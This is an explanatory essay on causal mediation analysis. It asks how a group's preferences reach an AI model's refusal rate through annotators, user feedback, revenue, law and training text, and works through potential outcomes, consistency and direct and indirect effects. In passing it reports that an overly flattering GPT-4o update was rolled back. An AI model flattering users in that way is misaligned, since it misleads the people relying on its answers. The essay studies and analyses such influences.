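# Measuring How Groups Influence AI Behaviour Indirectly: Annotators, Users, Markets, Laws and Training Text

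## What it means for an AI system to respond to a group indirectly

An AI system responds to a group indirectly when a change in what the group's members want alters the system's outputs through an intermediate step. Suppose that parents of school-age children come to want chatbots to decline questions about extreme dieting. None of them instructs the model, but some work as paid raters and mark down answers that give such advice, others click the thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription, a few hundred write to their legislators, and some publish articles that end up in the next model's training text. If the next model declines more of these questions, and would not have done so otherwise, the parents have influenced it. How much of that influence came through the raters and how much through the law is a separate question.

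The methods for answering it come from statistics. *Path analysis*, which traces an effect along chains of variables, goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and *causal mediation analysis* extends it to systems in which effects do not simply add up. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses an old medical example to show why separating the routes matters. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which encourages clots. The pill's total effect on clotting could therefore be near zero even though both routes are strong. A group's effects on a chatbot could offset each other in the same way if its lobbying raised refusals while its members cancelled their subscriptions, leaving the developer with customers who dislike refusals.

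### How a developer sets an assistant's behaviour

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a *base model* learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the public web. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets behind OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. The main stretch of pre-training used 4.05 terabytes, and later training used 3 gigabytes of worked examples in dialogue form and then 810 megabytes of preference comparisons. Anyone who writes for the web, including newspapers and governments, can affect the pre-training data. The later datasets are small enough that a modest number of people could shape them.

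The developer then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for the models in ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

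One common source of a signal is a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between answers to score new answers in their place. Most of these people are crowdworkers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that ChatGPT also asks its ordinary users to pick between two responses, presumably to train later reward models. *Preference training* is any training towards answers that people, or a reward model, rate more highly. The *annotator pool* is the set of people whose labels or comparisons are used in that training.

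A developer's *behaviour policy*, its written rules for how its model should act, guides the training data. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which Claude itself uses to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Outsiders have some input into these policies. Anthropic sought comments from experts while drafting, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes to public feedback, though staff from several departments approve the final text. A model may still not behave as the policy says. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) separates a model's intended behaviour from its enacted behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two differ in its own products. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it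 in ways nobody intended.

After training, a developer can still change an AI system's behaviour in two ways, by editing the system prompt and by releasing or withdrawing a model. The *system prompt* is text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's conversation, and changing it can alter behaviour within hours. OpenAI used both methods in April 2025, when it rewrote the system prompt and then rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Before a launch, the company also runs trials on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and how much they use the model, so users influence the release decision as well as the training data. Business customers can write their own system prompts, and legislators can influence any stage by regulating it.

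### Causes, with refusals as the outcome

Describing influence precisely requires an *outcome*, the thing that may change. Here the outcome is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, some of them about dieting, that a model declines to answer. Even the wording of the prompts has to stay the same. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that markers of race, gender and age in a user's own writing shifted answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. If parents wrote new prompts each year, a change in how they write could be mistaken for a change in the model. The same prompt can also draw different answers by chance, and Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers for each political statement they tested.

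The *treatment* is the cause under study, stated as a change that someone could make while holding other things fixed. Here it is a rise in the share of parents who want refusals, say from 40% to 60%. Each model then has two *potential outcomes*, in the notation that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, review: Y(1), the refusal rate if the rise happens, and Y(0), the rate if it does not. The effect is the difference,

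Y(1) − Y(0).

If the model would decline 150 of the 1,000 prompts with the rise and 120 without it, the effect is 3 percentage points. *Responsiveness* is this effect, the change in a model's outputs that a change in a group's preferences causes.

Only one of the two refusal rates can ever be observed, because the parents either changed their minds or did not. Statisticians usually deal with this problem by comparing averages across many units, such as job-seekers who did and did not take a training course. That method is mostly unavailable for a commercial chatbot, which is a single unit with one history.

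A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' job-training example, motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. For the chatbot, the confounder could be press reports of a teenager who came to harm after following a model's diet advice. The reports frighten parents and also lead the company's lawyers to demand stricter rules. Refusals then rise along with parental worry, but they would have risen even if no parent had read the news.

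A *mediator* is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome, such as the labels that parents give as raters. A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains what the arrows imply in terms of *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to set it by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. A developer who threw out this year's labels and reused last year's would be intervening on the labels. This would break the arrow from parents' views to the labels but leave the arrows downstream of the labels intact.

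### Direct, indirect and spurious responsiveness

*Indirect responsiveness* is the part of the effect that one or more named mediators carry. An experiment in *BA-DPO* (2026) comes close to a pure case. It simulated sixty annotators in three classes of twenty, gave them known biases towards gender-coded and race-coded markers in the text of an answer, and had four of them vote on each pair of responses. It then trained models on the votes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models took up the annotators' shared bias in every setting tested. Because the experimenters planted the bias, the influence almost certainly ran from the annotators to the models. A separate test with real annotators looked at length and formatting. The experiment therefore shows that annotators' biases can reach a model through their votes,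 but leaves open how strongly a preference for refusals would do so.

*Direct responsiveness* is the part of a system's response to a group that passes through none of the listed mediators. Suppose the list consists of annotator labels, user feedback, revenue, law and public text. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts. The company turned their disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The participants' preferences reached the behaviour policy without passing through any of the five mediators, so any resulting change in refusals would count as direct. The size of such a change is unknown because OpenAI announced edits to the policy's text, not a change in its models' answers.

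The same survey also shows *spurious responsiveness*, which is agreement between a group and a model that the group did not cause. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that a model produced by applying the existing Spec. OpenAI had not yet changed the Spec in response to the participants, so the 80% does not measure a response to the survey. Some of the agreement may reflect earlier influence, because the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, but the figure does not show whether it does. The same problem arises in content moderation. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) builds a stand-in annotator from each model's behaviour and computes which socio-demographic groups of human annotators are closest to it. On one dataset, the closest groups differed from model to model. A group could be close to a model because it shaped the model, because both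 learned from the same newspapers, or because the group happens to share the views of the people who shaped the model.

"Directness is relative to a variable set", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, so a "direct" effect need not be immediate or unassisted. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* makes the same point about medical studies, where "direct" and "indirect" have no definite sense until someone specifies the intermediate variable. Suppose that, of the parents' 3 points, 1 came through labels, 1.5 through thumbs-down clicks and 0.5 through a new law, and that the parts add up. A study that lists only labels as a mediator will report an indirect effect of 1 point and a direct effect of 2. A study that also lists user feedback will report an indirect effect of 2.5 points and a direct effect of 0.5. Both studies are right, and the total is 3 points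 in each.

The mediators can also be parts of the network itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses a change to the input text as the treatment, and neurons and attention heads as the mediators. A "direct effect" in that paper is one that bypasses a chosen neuron. It has nothing to do with annotators or laws, so it cannot be compared with a direct effect in the social sense.

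### The routes in one graph

The graph starts with group preferences and ends with the refusal rate. Five arrows run from group preferences to annotator labels, user feedback, revenue, law and public text. Each of these has an arrow to the developer's decisions about which data to keep, how to weight the reward signals, what to write in the behaviour policy and the system prompt, and which model to release. A final arrow runs from these decisions to the refusal rate.

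Revenue and law affect a model almost entirely through the developer's decisions. A cancelled subscription changes nothing inside a model until somebody at the company reacts to it. OpenAI says that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue. If it did so completely, revenue would have no effect on its decisions about responses, but a stated intention does not measure that effect. Labels, feedback and public text also affect outputs directly, because training absorbs them in bulk and nobody rules on each item. The developer still controls the conditions, partly by recruiting the raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected annotators who tended to agree with one another. A group whose members fail that screening cannot influence the model through labelling, however strong its views.

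Another arrow runs from group preferences to the developer's decisions without passing through the five mediators. It represents public consultations, private lobbying and employees who belong to the group. A double-headed arrow between the same two points represents their shared causes, such as the press reports about the teenager. The mediators also affect one another, since articles can change raters' minds and a new law can prompt articles. Finally, a model's outputs add to the public text of later years. Each variable therefore needs a date, because this kind of causal graph cannot contain loops.

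*Pass-through* is the share of a change at one link that reaches the next. In the simplest, linear case these shares multiply, so a group can have some influence at every link and still have little effect on the system's behaviour. Suppose half of a shift in parents' views shows up among the parents who work as raters, 40% of that shows up in the labels as a whole, and a quarter of the change in labels reaches the refusal rate. The overall pass-through is then 5%, and a 20-point shift in parents' views changes the refusal rate by one point.

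### What existing studies estimate

Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that estimates all of these routes for one commercial model, though they could have missed work published only elsewhere. The existing studies cover single links or single stages of training. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies potential outcomes to the annotator link alone. In its framework, each person has a hypothetical choice for every prompt and every pair of answers, and the data reveal only the few that someone asked about. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) presents a formal model in which several stakeholder groups act on one system at once, but it takes their stated preferences as given and does not specify how the system incorporates them, so it leaves out the routes.

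The closest empirical work compares models before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a series of invented disputes. Most of the base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven families, the chat version had shifted in the direction one would associate with the developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from no significant leaning to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Seven families is a small sample, and the six-to-one count could easily be luck (p = 0.125), though a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). If the finding holds, the change happens in post-training, where raters, policy writers, engineers and regulators all influence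 the model, but the study can't show how much each group contributed.

Ceron and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text of three open models correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88), and most of the base models already showed this pattern. The two results need not conflict. Bladon and Bent studied disputes between countries, while Ceron and colleagues studied matters such as migration and welfare, and they tested different models. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their forced-choice questions may miss leanings in a base model. Ceron and colleagues did not alter any text to test whether a model's answers would change, and the stances in the corpora they compared were very similar, which leaves little variation to learn from. Separating the effect of training text from that of raters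 would require training models on different text with the same raters, and then on the same text with different raters.

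## Whether a group's preferences can count as a cause

An experimenter who wanted to train one base model with two different sets of raters would first have to decide how the sets should differ. The treatment used so far, a rise in parents' support for refusals from 40% to 60%, does not specify this. A news story could frighten some parents, a campaign could persuade them, or sceptical parents could leave the group as their children grow up. If these changes lead to different refusal rates, the rise has no single effect on refusals.

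### The consistency condition

Statisticians call the condition at stake *consistency*. If A is the treatment that a unit actually received and Y is its outcome, then

if A = a, then Y = Y(a).

In words, the outcome that followed treatment a is the one that would have followed if someone had set the treatment to a. This looks too obvious to state until there are two ways of setting the treatment to a. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery. If survival depends on which of three surgeons operates, then Y(surgery) stands for three outcomes. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a, and Y(a) has one value only if

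Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′.

*Treatment-variation irrelevance* is the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. When it fails, the effect is still well defined once the analyst specifies the version.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, uses an invented example to show how much the version can matter. Total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person has "medium" total cholesterol if one is high and the other low. The risk of heart disease is 10% if HDL is the high one and 80% if LDL is. A drug that brings patients to medium cholesterol could leave them at either risk. A randomised trial of one drug would produce one of these figures, but its data would not show that another drug could produce the other. Observational data would not solve the problem either,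 because the paper's numbers imply that 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, an average that neither drug would produce.

A group's average opinion, like total cholesterol, summarises the variables that have the causal effects, in this case the views of individual members. A hypothetical pool of 500 raters includes 100 parents of school-age children. Sixty of these parents and 160 of the other 400 raters favour refusal, which makes 220 of the 500, or 44%. Support among the parents could rise to 70% in two ways. If ten parents change their minds, support in the whole pool rises to 230, or 46%. If instead the children of 14 parents who oppose refusal leave school, those parents no longer belong to the group, and support among the remaining 86 is also about 70%. Support in the whole pool stays at 44%, because the 14 still rate answers as they did before. A survey of parents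 of school-age children would show the same rise in both cases.

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, made this kind of argument against studies of body mass index (BMI) and mortality. The studies compare people at different BMIs without specifying how someone would move from one BMI to another, and different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI may lead to different mortality. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, accept that exercise and liposuction might differ in this way. But they object that if only well-specified interventions have effects, then states like obesity and high blood pressure can no longer be causes, and epidemiologists must give up much of what they have successfully studied. The objection matters here because a parent's wish for refusals is also a state.

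VanderWeele and Hernán give an example even closer to a measured preference. Using data on 229 older adults in Chicago, they split people into two groups at a score of 35 on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. The lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% interval 0.03 to 4.85), after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this figure estimates the result of a trial that assigns each person a loneliness level drawn at random from those found among similar people in the high or the low group. Nobody could run that trial, and because nobody knows what the underlying treatment is, it is hard to tell whether the adjustment covers the right confounders. Both problems also apply to a survey score for "wants more refusals".

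An estimate can still be useful when versions differ. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the usual estimator gives the average effect under whatever mix of versions occurred in the study, provided that the analyst adjusts for anything that influences both the treatment and its version. According to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), this result applies only to settings with the same mix. An estimate from a year in which one news story changed most parents' minds would poorly predict the effect of a year of campaigning. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) points out that timing can also be a version. For example, parents who change their minds a week after the developer stops collecting labels cannot affect that year's labels.

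Analysts can also report a range of effects, which Spirtes and Scheines consider the most informative answer when nobody knows the version. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) gives a method for calculating such a range. If there is enough money, it is better to test whether the version matters. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument that if several programmes in weight-loss trials reduce weight through different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself may be the cause of the improvement. Similarly, if a news story, a campaign and a school meeting each raised parents' support by ten points, and refusals rose equally each time, there would be good reason to think the preference was the cause.

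### Social categories as causes

Some statisticians deny that a characteristic like race or sex can cause anything. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) held that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation* recounts that he and Donald Rubin had summed up this view as "no causation without manipulation". Holland compared three explanations of a student's good exam result. He counted her teacher's coaching as a cause, because the teacher could have left her alone. He considered her being a woman only an association, because nobody could expose the same student to being a man. He found her studying hard to classify, because preventing her from studying would turn a voluntary act into something imposed on her.

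Preferences, like studying, can be encouraged but not imposed. A campaign can urge parents to want refusals but can't make them want them, so an experimenter can randomise only the campaign. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland still gave race a role in causal work, which was to show where the effect of some other intervention differs. An analyst who followed him would ask whether a campaign changes parents' labels more than other raters' labels, rather than what effect being a parent has.

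Other researchers have looked for a part of the category that someone could manipulate. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace the trait with other people's perception of it. For a chatbot company, that could mean sending staff identical complaints, half of them signed "a parent", and counting how many of each lead to a change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of separable elements and propose either exposing people to a racial cue or finding an element that varies within the group and that someone could alter. Parenthood also has separable elements, such as school newsletters, less free time and fears about a particular child. A researcher could vary the newsletters among parents, but this would measure the effect of a newsletter on parents, which is much narrower than the effect of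 parents on a model.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea that an analyst could change a category such as race and leave everything else the same. Courts rely on that idea. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". On the constructivist view, race consists partly of social facts, such as where people live and how institutions treat them, so an analyst who holds those facts fixed removes part of what race is and keeps only something like skin colour. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) makes this objection to Pearl's account of employment discrimination. In an essay for Phenomenal World (2020), Hu extends it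 to studies that look for an effect of race beyond inequalities in housing, education and health, and writes that their method "rests on logic that does not work".

The objection applies more strongly to some groups' preferences than to others'. Someone can be a parent without wanting an AI to refuse requests, so an analyst can coherently imagine parents changing that preference and still being parents. Vegetarians are a harder case because if more of them came to want to eat meat, many would stop being vegetarians, and the average preference among those who remained might not change. Political parties and religious denominations fall somewhere in between.

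Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the idea that a causal claim requires a feasible manipulation. His operator do(X = x) stands for an ideal intervention on X, even if any real policy would also disturb other things. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet drivers talk sensibly about how pressure affects the ride. Researchers likewise want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, even if governments can reduce smoking only through measures like advertising bans and taxes. That effect is stable across societies and helps to predict what many policies would achieve. On this account, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, so it cannot hold in one study and fail in another.

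The argument works for tyres because the ride depends on the pressure itself, however the pressure came about. AI behaviour rarely depends on the percentage of parents who want refusals in this way. A rater's label depends on that rater's own view, and no step in training takes the percentage as an input. A published poll is an exception, since legislators may react to the headline figure. Pearl calls BMI a coarse proxy and would describe obesity by a list of factors. He also accepts that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", has a range of effects. "Raise support among parents to 70%" is also partly specified until someone says which parents change. So although Pearl and Hernán disagree about what a cause is, an analyst of group averages has to supply much the same details to satisfy either of them.

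The analyst also doesn't have to settle whether parenthood is a cause. *Causal agnosticism about race* defends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, on the grounds that race often violates the conditions for inferring one. A study of an AI system can likewise leave the question about parenthood open and use either what parents want or how many of them rate answers as its treatment.

### Changing minds, changing shares and removing a group

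These treatments have different effects. Write s for the parents' share of the pool, p for support for refusal among parents and q for support among the other raters. Support in the whole pool is

s·p + (1 − s)·q = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44.

| Change | Parents' share | Support among parents | Support among others | Support in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |
| Ten of the 100 parents come to favour refusal | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
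| The developer doubles the parents' share | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| The developer removes the parents | 0% | – | 40% | 40% |

Only the change of minds measures responsiveness, which is an effect of preferences. Doubling or removing the parents measures an effect of recruitment. When parents change their minds, the pool moves by s times the change in p, so the effect depends on the group's size but not on how much parents differ from everyone else. When the developer changes the parents' share, the pool moves by the change in s times (p − q), which is zero if parents and the others favour refusal at the same rate. Suppose that rate is 40%. Removing every parent would leave the pool at 40%, and a researcher might conclude that parents had no influence. But if ten of the 100 parents instead came round to refusal, the pool would rise by two points.

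Removing the parents also has a different effect from having them all oppose refusal. If all 100 opposed it, support in the pool would fall to 32%, compared with 40% if they were removed.

Even these treatments can be carried out in more than one way. Doubling the share of parents gives 48% only if the new parents favour refusal at the same rate as the existing ones. If the developer hired the extra 100 in a country where 45% of parents favour refusal, only 225 of the 500 raters (45%) would favour it.

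### Disagreement within a group and agreement between groups

If 60 parents want refusal and 40 do not, calling refusal "the preference of parents" assumes majority rule, and with three options a majority vote may not produce a winner. Suppose a third of parents rank refusal first, then an answer with a warning, then a plain answer. Another third prefer the warning, then the plain answer, then refusal, and the rest prefer the plain answer, then refusal, then the warning. Two-thirds then prefer refusal to the warning, two-thirds prefer the warning to the plain answer, and two-thirds prefer the plain answer to refusal. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A developer who collected pairwise choices from these parents would find no option that a majority preferred to both of the others, even though every parent had a clear ranking.

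An average also doesn't show which members hold which view, and annotators in the same demographic group do disagree in practice. Suppose half of the 100 parents submit 18 labels a day and half submit two, so that parents supply a fifth of the pool's 5,000 daily labels. If ten of the busy parents switch to refusal, 180 labels change, or 3.6% of the total. If ten of the occasional raters switch, 20 labels change, or 0.4%. Support among parents rises from 60% to 70% in both cases. The two-point rise in the table assumes that the ten who switch submit an average number of labels for parents.

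It is also hard to tell which of two groups a model follows when the groups mostly agree. Suppose parents and nurses want the same response to 970 of 1,000 prompts. A model that matches one group on those 970 also matches the other, so only the remaining 30 can help show which group it follows. If the model's response matches the parents' on 18 of the 30, the match rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 75%, which is compatible with following either group. A regression with both groups' preferences as predictors has the same problem. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times what it would be if the groups' preferences were uncorrelated. Political scientists who study whether legislatures follow richer or middle-income voters also have too few disagreements to work with.

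When two variables are perfectly correlated, Spirtes and Scheines suggest dividing the analysis so that no part contains both. This makes the calculation possible, but each part would then credit one group with the combined effect of both. More data of the same kind would not help. Some nurses are also parents, so an experimenter who wants to change parents' views while holding nurses' views fixed has to leave the views of these people unchanged, which creates another version of the treatment.

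Changing each group's share of the annotators avoids part of this problem. Replacing 50 parents with 50 nurses would barely alter the labels on the 970 shared prompts, so the experiment would correctly measure a small effect there. But it would not show which group's change of mind would matter more.

### Treatments with a definite meaning

Most of these objections do not apply if the cause is defined as a specific change in a group's share of a pool. The change has to be described in some detail. For example, the developer replaces 100 randomly chosen non-parents with 100 parents from the same recruitment agency for the labelling round that starts in March, and keeps the prompts, the number of labels per rater and the training procedure the same. Measuring the effect of this change does not require deciding whether parenthood is a cause or what parents collectively want. But parents may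 differ from the people they replace in age, income and patience as well as in their views on refusal, and the effect includes the influence of all these differences. It excludes any influence parents have outside the pool, as customers, voters and writers.

A narrower treatment is to edit the labels. An experimenter could switch 2% of the pool's labels, all given by parents, from "answer" to "refuse" before training. The result would show how labels affect the model, but not whether a change in parents' views would ever produce those labels.

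A researcher who wants to change preferences themselves could send a message about the dangers of extreme dieting to a randomly chosen half of the parents in the pool. This would have a well-defined effect, but it would be the effect of the message, which might also make parents suspicious of all health advice and would work only on parents it can persuade. The effect of the signed complaints that Greiner and Rubin's approach suggests is equally well defined, but it leaves out the content of what parents want.

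When opinion shifts across a whole country, the best available treatment to study is usually a dated event, such as the press reports about the teenager. An event has a start date and a known form, so there is less doubt about which version of the treatment occurred. But its effect on refusals includes any influence that reached the developer without going through parents, in this case through the company's lawyers.

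## Splitting a total effect into the parts carried by each path

Suppose a campaign group spends a year trying to convince parents that chatbots should decline questions about extreme dieting. A developer then releases a model that refuses 39% of the test prompts. Without the campaign it would have refused 22%, so the total effect is 17 percentage points. Some of the parents work as annotators, so part of this effect came through their labels. The rest came through complaints, cancelled subscriptions and whatever else the campaign set off. Dividing the 17 points is easy if the effects of the paths add up. If the paths strengthen each other, the analyst also has to decide where to count the extra effect.

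### Path coefficients

Sewall Wright's form of path analysis handles the easy case. He used it to work out how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from accidents of development. Each arrow in the causal graph has a *path coefficient*, which is the change in the effect for a one-unit change in the cause when the effect's other causes stay the same. The effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all the paths. The pass-through calculation for parents' views applied this rule to a single path, multiplying a half, 40% and a quarter to get 5%.

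In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the version that most social scientists went on to use. It needs two regressions:

M = i + aA + error

Y = j + cA + bM + error

Here A is the treatment, M is the mediator, Y is the outcome, and i and j are constants. The coefficient a is the effect of the campaign on the labels, b is the effect of the labels on refusals with the campaign held fixed, and c is the effect of the campaign on refusals with the labels held fixed. The indirect effect is a × b and the direct effect is c. In Baron and Kenny's procedure, the researcher also checks that the treatment affects the outcome overall before looking for a mediator. A researcher who did this with the birth-control pill might have found no overall effect and stopped, because the pill's two effects on clotting could cancel out.

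### Elections and anticipation as two paths

Political scientists have tried to split the influence of public opinion in a similar way. The closest precedent is *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995), which examines two ways American public opinion could change policy. Voters can elect different politicians, who then make different policies. Or politicians already in office can judge how current opinion will affect them at the next election and change policy in advance, which the article calls rational anticipation.

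The researchers treated opinion as a single quantity, the electorate's overall policy preference. They built several indicators of policy activity for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and modelled how liberal policy was as a joint function of the two mechanisms. Policy in each institution, and in the government as a whole, responded to changes in opinion. The strength of the response and the mechanism behind it varied between institutions, as the researchers expected from the Constitution's design.

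In mediation terms, who holds office is the mediator and anticipation is the direct effect, which makes anticipation a residual. If an analyst observes opinion, officeholders and policy but not what politicians expect, any influence that doesn't change who holds office will look like anticipation, including lobbying and changes in politicians' own beliefs. The Supreme Court is an awkward case because its justices never face an election. A study of a chatbot company would have the same trouble if its mediator were the laws already passed, because it would count as a direct effect any tightening of refusals by managers who expect a law.

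Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, studied the American states from 1936 to 2014. Where the public was more liberal, policy later became more liberal, especially on social issues, though large changes took many years to build up. Party control of government appeared to carry only a fraction of this response, so they suggested that much of it came from incumbents adapting. But party control is a coarse mediator, because it stays the same when voters replace a conservative Democrat with a liberal one. An analysis that records only party control would attribute any resulting change in policy to adaptation.

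Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect Or Elect Policies?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the US House. They studied what happens when a party becomes much stronger in a district for reasons unconnected with its candidates' positions. If politicians adjust to voters, a stronger Democratic party should pull both parties' nominees to the left. It did not, and they concluded that voters "merely elect policies". Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, found the same with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012.

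These findings can be partly reconciled because Lee and colleagues varied a party's electoral strength, not what voters wanted. A legislator could ignore the party's odds in one district and still respond to a change in national opinion. Political scientists have decades of votes and election results but still disagree about how much of voters' influence comes from anticipation. Outsiders have no comparable records of decisions inside AI companies.

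### Four refusal rates

The campaign's 17 points can be split exactly if the equations behind them are known. Let A be 1 if the campaign takes place and 0 if it does not. Let M be the share of annotator comparisons that favour refusal, and Y the refusal rate. Suppose that

M = 0.40 + 0.20A

Y = 0.10 + 0.05A + 0.30M + 0.10AM.

The campaign raises the share of comparisons that favour refusal from 40% to 60%. The last term in the second equation is an *interaction*, which makes the effect of one variable depend on the level of another. A ten-point rise in M adds 3 points to the refusal rate without the campaign and 4 points with it. This could happen if complaints from parents led the developer to give its safety signal more weight in training, so that each label favouring refusal had a larger effect.

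Write Y(a, m) for the refusal rate if someone set A to a and M to m, and M(a) for the value that M would take if someone set A to a. The campaign and the labels can then combine in four ways:

| | Labels as they would be without the campaign (M = 0.40) | Labels as they would be with the campaign (M = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign (A = 0) | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Campaign (A = 1) | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The total effect is 0.39 − 0.22 = 0.17. Ordinarily, only those two rates could occur. The 0.31 is the rate if the campaign went ahead but raters labelled as if it had not, and the 0.28 is the rate if raters labelled as if there had been a campaign but nothing else changed.

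The *controlled direct effect* compares the two levels of the treatment while someone fixes the mediator at a chosen value m. With E for the average,

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] = 0.05 + 0.10m.

The controlled direct effect is 9 points if the developer fixes the labels at 40% in favour of refusal, and 11 points if it fixes them at 60%. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl explains, an analyst can block the indirect path by holding the mediator constant, but the direct path has no variable to hold constant.

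The *natural direct effect* leaves the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09.

The *natural indirect effect* leaves the treatment alone and changes the mediator from the value it would have without the treatment to the value it would have with it. This can be done with A at either level:

NIE with A at 1 = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = 0.39 − 0.31 = 0.08

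NIE with A at 0 = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 0.28 − 0.22 = 0.06.

James Robins and Sander Greenland laid the foundations for these definitions in 1992. Pearl later added the word "natural", because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had for each individual rather than one the analyst picks for everybody.

The natural direct effect here equals the controlled direct effect at m = 0.40, the value M takes without the campaign. Pearl gives an example in which natural and controlled effects differ. A drug causes headaches, and one patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug. The drug works on him only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect on him is zero, because he would take no aspirin if he were not on the drug, and the drug does not work without it. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor fixes his aspirin at an effective dose.

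The controlled and natural effects have different practical uses. A developer that plans to buy a set of labels with a known share in favour of refusal needs the controlled effect at that share. The natural effect measures how much the campaign would still raise refusals if the developer shielded its raters from the campaign. Pearl describes this kind of shielding as deactivating a path. The raters keep labelling in their various ways, but without the campaign's influence.

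### The mediation formula

An analyst cannot observe the 0.31 directly, because no model was trained during a campaign that its raters had missed. The analyst can instead calculate it from observable quantities, using Pearl's *mediation formula*. Suppose that the developer trains a separate version of its model for each of many national markets, using local raters, and that the campaign runs in only some of those markets.

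The derivation has three steps. The average refusal rate with the campaign and the no-campaign labels can be broken down by the value that the labels would take without the campaign:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m).

The symbol Σₘ means "add up over every possible value m", P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "among markets where". Next, assume that what a market's labels would be without the campaign carries no information about what its refusal rate would be with the campaign and labels m. The condition after the bar can then go:

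E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m).

Finally, if nothing confounds the treatment or the mediator, observed averages and frequencies can replace the hypothetical ones:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0).

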